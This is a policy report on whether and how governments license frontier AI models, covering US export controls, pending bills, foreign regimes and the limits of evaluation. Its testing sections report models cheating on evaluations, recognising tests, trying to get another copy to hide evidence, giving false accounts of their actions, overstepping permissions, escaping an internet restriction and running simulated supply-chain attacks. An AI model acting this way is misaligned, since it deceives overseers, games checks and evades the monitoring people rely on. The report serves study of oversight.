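On the day Commerce partly relented over Mythos 5, OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Officials had asked for the limited release. Altman called this "bad news" because the company had planned to release the model to everyone at once. Twelve days later, on 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. The Center for American Progress, which recounts these events in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, thinks OpenAI had taken note of what happened to Anthropic.

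The voluntary framework was due at the start of August. Just before then, Hess wrote in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (2026) that it was unclear how the review would work, which models it would cover and whether it was really voluntary. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. In mid-October, Conner listed in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) what outsiders still didn't know, including who had seen the framework and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with other governments. That last question matters to Britain because its AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before the model's release.

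At the end of September the White House announced the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", a public agreement with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Each company promised to set up internal controls that monitor its models' abilities and behaviour, give a team the authority to run them, have an outside auditor check both, and put an independent board committee in charge of oversight.

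Under this accord, companies don't need the government's permission, and each chooses its own auditor. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* welcomes that flexibility. It suggests that the Federal Trade Commission could punish a company for breaking a public promise, which would give the accord some force. But it criticizes the accord for not specifying when, how or on what grounds the government may intervene. The accord therefore did little to resolve the uncertainty that the June controls had created.

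### Does this amount to licensing?

The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the steps together created a licensing system, though none did so alone. In its account, the president now decides what standards new models must meet, who gets them early and when the public may use them, although Congress never gave him that power. It says the secrecy would make favouritism easy, but concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar.

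The administration's case begins with the order itself, which disclaims any mandatory licence. OpenAI agreed to the limited launch, and Commerce lifted the controls on Anthropic in under three weeks. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". But when a congressman at the same hearing asked how the government could make the next developer come forward voluntarily, Kessler replied that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the order's procedure, S&P Global (2026) reports.

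Of the two June cases, Anthropic's was licensing in the ordinary sense, because the letter prohibited an activity unless the department permitted it. The letter's terms covered only foreigners, and its legality was doubtful, but for two weeks neither model was available to anyone. OpenAI's case fits the definition of de facto licensing, because the company waited for official consent that no law required before its general release.

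It is harder to say whether a standing system exists. Two cases in a single month don't prove that later releases also waited for consent, and nobody outside the government and the companies can check the framework's text. By default a developer may still release a model, but it has to consider that Commerce might object. This resembles notification, but ordinary notification rules specify a waiting period and the grounds for objection, and the United States has published neither for developers.

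Kessler's threat works only if the law really lets his bureau control access to a model, which is far from settled.

### Is using a chatbot an export?

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require licences for exports of goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. Usually a company checks whether its product is on the department's control list, which has more than 3,000 entries, and whether it needs a licence for the destination. Other rules apply to particular customers and uses, whatever the product. To apply one of these quickly, the department can send a private "is-informed" letter telling a company that it now needs a licence for something it could previously export without one.

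Commerce has often sent such letters to American chip companies about particular customers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says the method is not new but calls the June letter's breadth unprecedented, because it covered every foreign national.

The letter relied on two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a section of the 2018 Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that allows an is-informed letter when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries. The second ground fits the letter badly because it covers only a short list of countries, such as China and Russia, and the letter also stopped a Canadian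 nurse from using Fable 5.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* raises the more basic objection that using a model may not be an export at all. Under the export rules, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. Sending a foreigner a model's weights would probably qualify. But someone who types a question into Fable 5 receives only an answer, not the weights or code. The department said in 2016 that merely having potential access to technology isn't a release, and it has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

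The department's best reply rests on distillation, in which a rival asks a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese developers of doing this. If enough answers can reproduce much of a model's ability, giving access to it may amount to gradually giving away the technology. The essay doubts that this would persuade a court, because the rules do not treat giving a finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though engineers can sometimes work out the source code from the program.

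An article on the national security website Lawfare is more favorable to the government and finds at least a "facially plausible" legal framework. One company sued on 23 June, but Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, so a court had less reason to decide the legal question. Congress has also exempted export control decisions from the general law for challenging federal agencies in court. A developer that received such a letter could still argue that the department had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, but would find it harder to argue that the decision was badly reasoned.

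Is-informed letters also go through less review inside the government. The departments of State, Defense and Energy review export licence applications, but Kessler said an is-informed letter doesn't need their formal agreement, and the June letter went out without such a review. The House members asked whether Commerce had skipped a consultation and public notice that the 2018 Act requires for controls on emerging technologies.

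*Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, an Institute for Law & AI memorandum from before Trump's second term, surveyed the laws a president could use to license AI without Congress. It listed export controls among the most promising but concluded that a complete system would need new legislation. The events of June support that conclusion. Export law let the government stop two models within hours, but it gave officials no tests to apply and no reason to look at anything except foreign access.

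### Licences for chips

The export rules have applied for much longer to the chips that developers use to train models. An American company can buy any number of these chips without a licence, but selling the most advanced ones to China requires one. In December 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers.

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the US Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May 2026. These included 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which the Pentagon now classes as Chinese military companies. Nvidia and AMD had not shipped any of the approved chips by 11 May, and Nvidia has since said that it stopped H200 shipments to China. The approvals therefore show how willing the department was to allow exports, but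 they are weak evidence of how much computing power Chinese developers gained.

These licences also control where a chip goes more effectively than who uses it. Chinese developers could rent time on restricted chips in data centres outside China, and Commerce issued an interim rule on 16 November to address this. A week later it blacklisted seven firms, including Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of helping to get restricted chips into China. Members of both parties want to go further in the annual defence bill. One proposal, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would stop Chinese customers for good from buying the most advanced chips or using them remotely.

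### Who could stop a model under the pending bills?

The bills before Congress would mostly replace the power improvised in June 2026 with one written into law. They differ in who may stop a model, what that person must find first, and whether a judge is involved before or after the model is stopped.

The FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in the House in summer 2026, would require developers to report incidents, undergo independent audits and keep assessing their models' safety. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), it would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use after finding that the activity "presents an imminent catastrophic risk".

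The AI Kill Switch Act, which the Democrat Ted Lieu plans to promote, would require developers to maintain the technical ability to shut down their systems. The homeland security secretary could order a shutdown after a system had caused certain kinds of catastrophic incident. This power could limit harm that has already started, but it would be of little use against harm that happens all at once.

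Anthropic's draft, by contrast, would leave the decision to a federal judge. This protects a developer from an official who acts on a misunderstanding, but it might be slow in an emergency. The government would also have to prove its case with evidence that the developer largely controls.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar go furthest with their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would bar the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until Congress sets up a federal agency to protect the public. Its definition of superintelligence includes the ability to speed up AI research, get into secured systems without authorisation, and keep running when a human tries to shut it down. If a model needed to meet only one or two of these criteria, some existing models might qualify, since developers already use AI in their research and OpenAI's agents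 broke into Hugging Face in July.

| Proposal | Who may stop a model | On what finding | When a court comes in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls, as used in June 2026 | Commerce secretary | Risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence | Afterwards, on narrow grounds |
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk | Normally afterwards, if the developer sues |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland security secretary | The system has caused a catastrophic incident | Normally afterwards, if the developer sues |
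| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | Imminent catastrophe | Before the order |
| Sanders and Casar | Congress itself, by a ban and a pause | None for each model, if it falls within the definition | When a developer disputes that the law covers it |

The FRONTIER Act, the AI Kill Switch Act and Anthropic's draft would not create a licence. Under each, a developer could release a model unless the government found a reason to stop it. The Sanders and Casar bill would reverse that default, but for now it offers no permission that anyone could apply for. Hawley and Blumenthal's 2025 bill, which would penalise release without clearance, is the closest of these to licensing.

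### The states and the new Congress

State laws rely on disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. Those with revenue above $500m a year must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. All covered developers must publish a report with each new frontier model, and tell the state about serious safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The attorney general can seek up to $1m for each violation, but no official can hold up a release. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Its first version would have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the legislature and the governor agreed to drop this.

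In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, and the bills in Congress could also override them. Lori Trahan, a Democratic sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, was rewriting it in November to override only weaker state laws. Her version would also add audits of systems that help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Politico reported that she might go ahead without him.

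Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, with at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. The new majority, which takes over in January, has promised hearings on chip exports and on AI companies' safety incidents. A new House caucus on AI safety has members from both parties. Outside groups are also pressing for a law. One of them, a business leaders' association called Leadership Now Project, wants the government to be able to halt the deployment of models that pose catastrophic risks.

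A statute is still far from certain. Trump can veto any bill, and overriding him would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Even if every Democrat voted to override, they would need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Emergency powers to stop a model have backers in both parties, so they look more likely to pass than a requirement to get permission before every release. State legislatures may move faster, since Democrats also gained six governorships.

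### Europe asks to be told

The June controls also cut off European customers, and some European lawmakers called Washington's power over the models a "kill switch". The European Union's law gives EU officials a different kind of control.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold, or of learning that it will. It may argue that its model does not pose systemic risk, and the Commission can also designate models below the threshold. The developer must also keep technical documentation, test the model, assess and reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025.

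This procedure doesn't require the Commission's consent, so a developer that has notified the Commission and done the required work can release its model without waiting for an answer. Many developers have signed a voluntary code of practice that explains how to comply. Under the code, they send the Commission a safety report on each of these models around the time of release.

Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the rules. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and require access to the model, including its source code. If it finds a breach or a serious risk, it can ask the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of the company's worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher, and the EU's highest court can review them.

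On paper, the EU system is stronger than the American one because it has a published threshold, a named authority and stated grounds for intervention. But its effect depends on whether the Commission acts after a model is released, and a recall would come too late if the weights had already been published.

### China's filing

China's interim rules on generative AI came into force in August 2023. A company that offers the public a service able to influence opinion or mobilise people, which includes almost any chatbot, must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. The rules don't apply to research or systems that a company doesn't offer to the public.

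Filing a generative AI service in China involves more than notifying the regulator. Companies apply to the local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, which passes the file to the national office, and wait for an answer before opening the service to the public. The 2022 algorithm rules, on which this duty builds, let companies file up to ten working days after launch. Baidu opened its chatbot Ernie Bot to everyone on 31 August 2023, after receiving clearance. By the end of 2024 the administration had listed 302 services, 238 of them added that year.

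Under a 2024 technical standard, the company's assessment should include a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, and at least 90% of a sample of 1,000 answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a separate set that it should answer. Regulators rarely set an explicit limit on false alarms, but this one stops a company from passing with a model that refuses everything.

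Officials also test the models. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that they ask companies' models batches of questions, many about politically sensitive subjects. The newspaper also reported that one company failed the first time without learning exactly why and spent months making changes.

The filing therefore works as pre-market approval, because the service cannot open to the public until the authority accepts the file, and the applicant has to show that it passes. But the approval mainly covers what a chatbot says. The first category in the list of risks is content that violates "core socialist values", and most of the others concern discrimination, commercial misconduct and people's legal rights. The system therefore gives little evidence on whether officials could judge if a model can hack or help make weapons, the abilities that Western proposals want a licence to cover.

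### India's two weeks of permission

India also briefly tried to require government permission for some AI models. On 1 March 2024, after Google's Gemini gave an answer about Prime Minister Narendra Modi that angered the government, the technology ministry issued an advisory telling online platforms to get its explicit permission before offering "under-tested" or unreliable AI models to Indian users. It did not define these terms, and lawyers doubted that an advisory could create such a duty. Start-ups and investors protested, and a minister said the advisory was aimed at large platforms. On 15 March the ministry replaced it with one that dropped the permission requirement and asked for labels on unreliable models.

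| Where | What a developer must do before release | Who can stop a model, and when | What it amounts to |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, federal | Nothing by statute; the June order invites it to share covered models for up to 30 days | Commerce, through export controls, on disputed legal grounds | Voluntary on paper; de facto licensing in the case of GPT-5.6 |
| California, and New York from January 2027 | Publish a safety plan and information about the model | No official in advance; the state can seek fines afterwards | Disclosure and incident reporting |
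| European Union | Notify the Commission above 10^25 operations; test, document and reduce risks | The Commission, after finding a breach or serious risk | Notification with safety standards |
| China | Pass a security assessment and complete a filing, for services open to the public | The Cyberspace Administration, by not accepting the filing | Pre-market approval in practice, mainly of content |
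| India | Obtain no permission | No AI licensing authority; general laws apply | No licence since the ministry withdrew its 2024 advisory |

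## Can an AI model be tested well enough to license it?

China's standard for chatbots specifies how many test questions a company must ask and what share of the answers must be acceptable. No government has a comparable pass mark for whether a model could help someone make a weapon or escape its developer's control, although these dangers are the main reason for most Western licensing proposals. The earlier example of 100 products assumed that a review would stop 80% of the dangerous ones. Nobody can estimate that share for frontier AI, because researchers have no collection of catastrophic models to test the review on.

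### What drug approval takes for granted

*An FDA for AI*, a conference paper by Carpenter and Ezell (2024), asks whether frontier AI meets the conditions that make drug approval work. Daniel Carpenter is the political scientist who studied the FDA's deadlines. The paper defines approval regulation as compulsory testing combined with a veto, and argues that each power strengthens the other. A regulator usually wants more evidence than a firm would gather for itself, so the firm tests more. A drug company also earns most from its newest products, so it has a reason to behave well toward the regulator that will judge the next one.

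Much of this also applies to frontier AI. There are few frontier developers, and they too depend on a stream of new models. Training takes so much computing that cloud providers could notice an unreported run. Carpenter and Ezell think rising costs may keep the industry small enough to supervise, but that cheaper methods could have the opposite effect.

Other conditions fit AI badly. Every patient takes the same drug, but anyone who trains an AI model further or builds new software around it can change its risks. An incident with one version of a model may therefore reveal little about the next. The company that deploys a model may not have trained it, and may lack the information to test it properly.

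Drug regulators also know roughly what can go wrong. Many drugs strain the liver, and doctors can measure the damage and predict where it leads. With AI, the list of possible harms is uncertain. Developers rely heavily on red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, and Carpenter and Ezell compare this to the stress tests that regulators run on banks. Both test only for problems that somebody has thought of. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the stress tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

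Carpenter and Ezell conclude that the conditions for effective approval may not exist yet, mainly because tests and restrictions are hard to enforce and testers lack large samples and established warning signs for catastrophic risk. They don't call these obstacles permanent or say that approval should be the goal. They also warn that a tester's ability to imagine the end of the world does not by itself justify the strictest possible rule.

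### A drug trial and a model evaluation side by side

| | Drug trial | Evaluation of an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Patients like those who will take the drug | Tasks and prompts that the testers chose |
| Endpoint | Often something patients care about, such as pain over 48 hours | Usually a stand-in, such as a score on expert questions or a simulated attack |
| Dose | A fixed amount, printed on the label | Varies with computing time, tools, permissions and the number of copies |
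| Change after approval | The tablet stays the same | The developer updates the model, and users connect it to new tools |

A model can pass a test and still give many dangerous answers in use. Suppose testers send a model 3,000 ordinary requests, chosen at random, and get no dangerous answer. At the usual 95% confidence level, the true rate could still be as high as one in 1,000. Each day, a service that answers 100 million such requests might then give 100,000 dangerous answers. Even that calculation is optimistic, because attackers look for requests that work and repeat them rather than choosing at random. Amazon's researchers got around Fable 5's safeguards even though Britain's AI Security Institute had helped to test them.

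The endpoint is harder to fix. The outcome that matters most is a catastrophe, and nobody can run an AI evaluation through to one, so the evidence always consists of stand-ins. The FDA also accepts stand-ins, and for some diseases it approves most new drugs on that basis, but researchers can later check whether the drugs that shrank tumours also saved lives. They can't check AI test scores this way because there is no series of AI catastrophes to compare them with.

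In the summer of 2026, OpenAI found that a model trained to work for long periods failed in ways its pre-release tests had not captured. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how, during limited internal use, the model's persistence gave it more chances to do something unwanted. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and then let some staff use the model again. The episode supports Gans's point that some harms show up only in use, and it suggests that a small group of users can reveal them, much as early drug trials do.

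The FDA's advance approval of software updates wouldn't work for a general-purpose AI model, because it relies on a product having one purpose. The model would need a fixed set of tests for every dangerous use, and its developer would have to repeat them after each significant update.

### One model, three results

METR, a Californian non-profit that evaluates AI models, gives them software tasks and measures a task's length by how long skilled people need to complete it. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time. In June 2026 METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, part of the release that OpenAI delayed at officials' request. It detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested in the same set-up (METR, 2026). METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method that the task forbids. In one task the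 model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

The time horizon depends on how the testers count these attempts.

| Treatment of the cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's standard method | About 11 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Far outside the range METR considers reliable |

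The middle interval extends to more than five years of full-time work. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* compares the result to a bathroom scale that reads 130 pounds for someone barefoot and over 3,000 for the same person in boots. If a law refused a licence to any model with a time horizon above 40 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would pass by METR's standard method and fail by the other two. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement.

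METR, an independent evaluator, still judged that the model could not fully automate AI research. This was its most important conclusion, and it was based on the long-term trend in AI and on other test scores, which were supplied by OpenAI, the model's developer.

Handling cheating better would not have fully fixed the measurement, because the tasks are now too easy for the best models. METR had already warned in May that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with its current set of tasks. Longer tasks are expensive to make, because someone has to work out how long a skilled person would take to do them. If a licensing law named a particular set of tasks, officials might have to replace the set every few months.

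Narrower tests have done better. The AI Security Institute ran models in simulations to see whether they would carry out an unauthorised supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that the target relies on. GPT-6 Astra did so more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* reports that, with OpenAI's protections against hacking switched off, GPT-6 Astra did so in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%. A gap that wide lets a regulator rank the two models on this hazard, but the regulator would still have to decide what rate is acceptable.

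### A yardstick without tasks

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity as a measure that models could not outgrow so easily. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text it has not seen, and lower is better. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) gives OpenAI's figures as logarithms: about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for the model that began solving open mathematics problems. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct next piece a probability of about 37%, and the newest model about 47%.

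Pachocki wants developers to agree on minimum values to maintain until they can understand and monitor their models better. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Altman co-wrote, later called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, on 30 November. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the company wants the first threshold to focus on whether a developer can reliably monitor its model's behaviour.

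Pachocki lists the weaknesses of perplexity as a measure. Training and test texts vary between developers, and perplexity does not translate into particular abilities. Step-by-step reasoning makes a model more capable without lowering its perplexity, so perplexity misses these gains, as a threshold based on training compute does. OpenAI also took its figures from its private code, which other developers cannot use. Perplexity could help officials decide when to examine a model more closely, but it does not show whether the model is safe.

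### When the model recognises the test

An AI model, unlike a drug, may behave differently when it is being tested. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its test environment, and OpenAI reported incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. If a model can tell a test from real use, its good behaviour in the test is weaker evidence of how it will behave in use.

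METR found it reassuring that the bad behaviour was so obvious, because this suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would also have caught something worse. If future models showed far fewer problems, METR could become more worried, since the models might have learned to avoid detection. It credits OpenAI with not training the model on the content of its written reasoning, because such training would give the model a reason to hide its intentions there.

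A licence that set a maximum rate of visible misbehaviour as its pass mark would reward developers for removing the signs of misbehaviour, whether or not they had removed the cause. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI now recommends that developers track how often models recognise tests, and set levels at which further work must stop. That helps only as long as the recognition is visible. METR thinks that a traditional evaluation before release cannot settle the matter, and that outsiders would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

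### The model that OpenAI did not release

In September 2026, testing led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, about a month after GPT-6 Astra. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that internal tests found more deceptive behaviour than in the earlier model, including false accounts of its own actions. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and on reporting its work to users.

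According to the Wall Street Journal report quoted in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, the new model also continued tasks without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe. It had improved in being less inclined to give up on difficult tasks, but OpenAI's problem was that persistence is hard to separate from overstepping.

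The case shows that tests can detect a decline from one version to the next, and that a developer will sometimes act on the result. But comparing a model with its predecessor is easier than deciding whether it is safe enough to exist, and these faults were not well hidden. OpenAI also gave up relatively little by cancelling the release. GPT-6 Astra had only just come out, and Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI will look for the cause and use the same base model for later versions. Altman described the decision as part of the "normal course" of business. OpenAI ran the tests, set the standard and made the decision, so the episode doesn't show how a company would respond if an outsider refused to approve a model the company badly wanted to sell.

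### Safety cases

In a safety case, a developer must argue that its own system is safe enough for a stated use, and a reviewer looks for flaws in the argument. A fixed test instead puts the same questions to every model. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) points out that older safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. Britain has required them for offshore oil platforms since the early 1990s, after a disaster on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends them for decisions about both developing and deploying a system. It defines "safe enough" as posing no unacceptable risk, so someone must still decide which risks are acceptable.

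A small part of a safety case might look like this, with invented figures:

- Claim: the AI agents in this training run will not damage any computer outside the company.
- Argument: the agents work in a sealed environment. If one gets out, monitoring software will notice, and staff will stop the run before the agent does any harm.
- Evidence: in 1,000 attempts, the company's best models escaped from the environment once. The monitor caught 95 of 100 planted examples of misbehaviour. In drills, staff stopped the run within ten minutes.

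If the two safeguards fail independently, an agent will escape unnoticed about once in 20,000 attempts (1/1,000 × 5/100). A good reviewer would question that assumption, because a model clever enough to escape may also be better at avoiding the monitor, much as a single stuck valve defeated both pumps in the reactor example.

The reviewer would also check the argument against real incidents. On 20 September an OpenAI agent in training got around a restriction on internet access and contacted a public chatbot. Mint reports that monitoring alerted the company after 15 minutes, but that the run continued for roughly two and a half hours. The incident supports the claim that monitors notice an escape but undermines the claim that staff stop the run in time.

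Researchers at Anthropic have published sketches of safety cases and say a full one could easily run to hundreds of pages. Ideally it would put an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe, though they think a mathematical guarantee is probably out of reach.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, says that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for success at tasks. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can soon be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of ability. The guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not deployment.

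The review procedure is more demanding than that modest language suggests. According to 卜's Chinese summary, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a colleague who did not help draft the case writes a dissent that looks for flaws, and the training team has to answer it. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. Training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges an urgent alert in time. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds that a model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before public release.

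A licensing authority could use nearly the same procedure and give one of the vetoes to an official, but the official would need to understand the evidence as well as the people who wrote the case do.

A safety case can also become a mere formality. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people aboard died, although contractors had recently completed a safety case for the type. In 2009 an official review by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people responsible had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway and had left many of its hazards unresolved. AI developers have an even stronger motive to assume that their models are safe.

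### Who would do the testing?

Carpenter and Ezell note that American government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022. Frontier AI has only a few developers, so it would need far fewer examiners, but they would have to be unusually skilled. Britain's AI Security Institute, one of the best-staffed government bodies in the field, said in 2025 that it had more than 100 technical staff. That year it advertised research salaries of up to about £145,000, and the leading developers often paid much more. Government institutes also depend largely on developers' goodwill for early access to models.

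American officials might get that access by law without gaining a veto. *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, by thezvi, describes OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for federal legislation, which would make evaluation of the most capable models compulsory. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would be the tester, and it could recommend safeguards but not "approve or block deployments". By Carpenter and Ezell's reasoning, the lack of a veto would also weaken the testing, because a developer that doesn't need a good result has less reason to run the tests officials want. The policy analyst Dean Ball sees an advantage in the arrangement, because he thinks open testing by a civilian agency is less likely to grow into a hidden licensing system than the classified tests in President Trump's June order.

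Private evaluators are the other candidates. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four of them, and thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out the terms:

- Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, to examine whether models could secretly work against the company and whether its safeguards would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far.
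- Transluce will spend six weeks checking the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, which measure whether models act as people intend.
- Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

Altman had promised in September that independent evaluators would get access similar to an employee's. But the evaluators can't read the company's internal messages, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. None of them will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed said the terms make it easy for the company to hide what it wants. They have a dispute with OpenAI, but the restrictions are in the terms themselves. Apollo can publish unfavourable findings, and can say so if OpenAI refuses to confirm something an employee told it, but a resident inspector at an American nuclear plant has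 far more freedom.

METR disclosed a similar problem in its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI reviewed the text before publication and could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on confidential information. METR did not change its conclusions, but said the public should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

States have begun to give private evaluators a legal role. California's governor signed two bills on 9 September, SB 813 and AB 1405, which set up a framework for independent evaluation and audits of AI systems, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. The auditors' independence will depend on who chooses and pays them, as it did for the early steamboat inspectors and for Boeing's in-house checkers. A state that licenses auditors can revoke the licences of those who pass every system, if it repeats some of their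 tests itself.

Auditors also need a standard to audit against. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to found a Standards Authority for Frontier AI by early 2027, so the first detailed standards may come from the companies that have to meet them.

### Regulators that began with poor tests

Supporters of licensing can reply that no regulator started with good tests. The first American drug law gave officials no veto over new drugs. Carpenter and Ezell describe how the FDA's methods developed alongside pharmacology, statistics and cancer research, and how drug regulation took most of a century to reach its present form. The Atomic Energy Commission licensed reactors for about two decades before the Rasmussen study estimated how often a core would melt. If regulators had waited for reliable methods, they might never have developed them, because firms had little reason to pay for trials that nobody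 required.

The comparison leaves out the harm that prompted each reform, since Congress tightened drug law only after the sulfanilamide poisonings and again after thalidomide. Carpenter and Ezell prefer gradual experiment, but they accept that after the worst kind of AI disaster it may be hard to recover and apply the lesson. They think regulators could learn a good deal from registration, reporting and incident records before anyone has a veto. Even *Certified Safe*, which argues for approval regulation, lists preparations that governments should seriously pursue before applying it to frontier models.

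How much a poor test matters also depends on the decision that relies on it. If officials permit one more stage of training, or release to a few hundred users, they can reverse that decision after seeing the results. They can't undo the publication of a model's weights, so a test that is good enough for a limited step may be far too weak for approving publication.

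## Would licensing protect incumbents, miss foreign and open models, or be abused?

Critics of AI licensing also raise objections that better tests would not resolve. They say licences would protect the leading companies from competition, fail to reach models published abroad, restrict speech, and let officials reward friends and punish enemies.

### The cost of getting in

*Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, an essay in AI as Normal Technology, argues that licences would leave a handful of companies in control of the best AI. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote it when GPT-4 was the leading model, think this concentration would make AI more dangerous. If thousands of apps run on one model, someone who finds a flaw in it can attack all of them. If most employers screen applicants with the same model, one bad score can shut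 a person out of a whole profession. Narayanan and Kapoor also see the companies' lobbying for licences as regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it regulates.

Other industries offer some evidence on how licensing affects new entrants. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) cites one study that put the median cost of developing a new drug at about $1.1bn, and another that found new high-risk medical devices faced meaningful competition only from established firms. The drug figure includes the cost of failed research and of trials that a careful company would run anyway, so it doesn't measure the cost of the licence.

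Two economists came closer to isolating the effect of the rules. Stephen Ryan studied American cement makers after Congress tightened the Clean Air Act in 1990 and required large plants to hold operating permits. He estimated that the changes made it much more expensive to enter the industry and cost the market between $810m and $3.2bn, while existing producers benefited from fewer new rivals. Ariel Stern found that the first company to bring a new kind of medical device to the FDA waited about seven months longer for approval than later entrants, and that small firms were less likely to go first.

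The public benefit of licensing varies. Guha and colleagues cite research finding that licensing early American midwives reduced deaths among mothers. But Morris Kleiner and colleagues found that strict limits on what nurse practitioners may do raised the price of a child's check-up by 3–16% with no visible gain in quality. Licensing can also exclude people for reasons unrelated to competence. Guha and colleagues cite one account in which licensing rules combined with racist admissions at schools and unions to drive many Black Americans out of medicine and plumbing.

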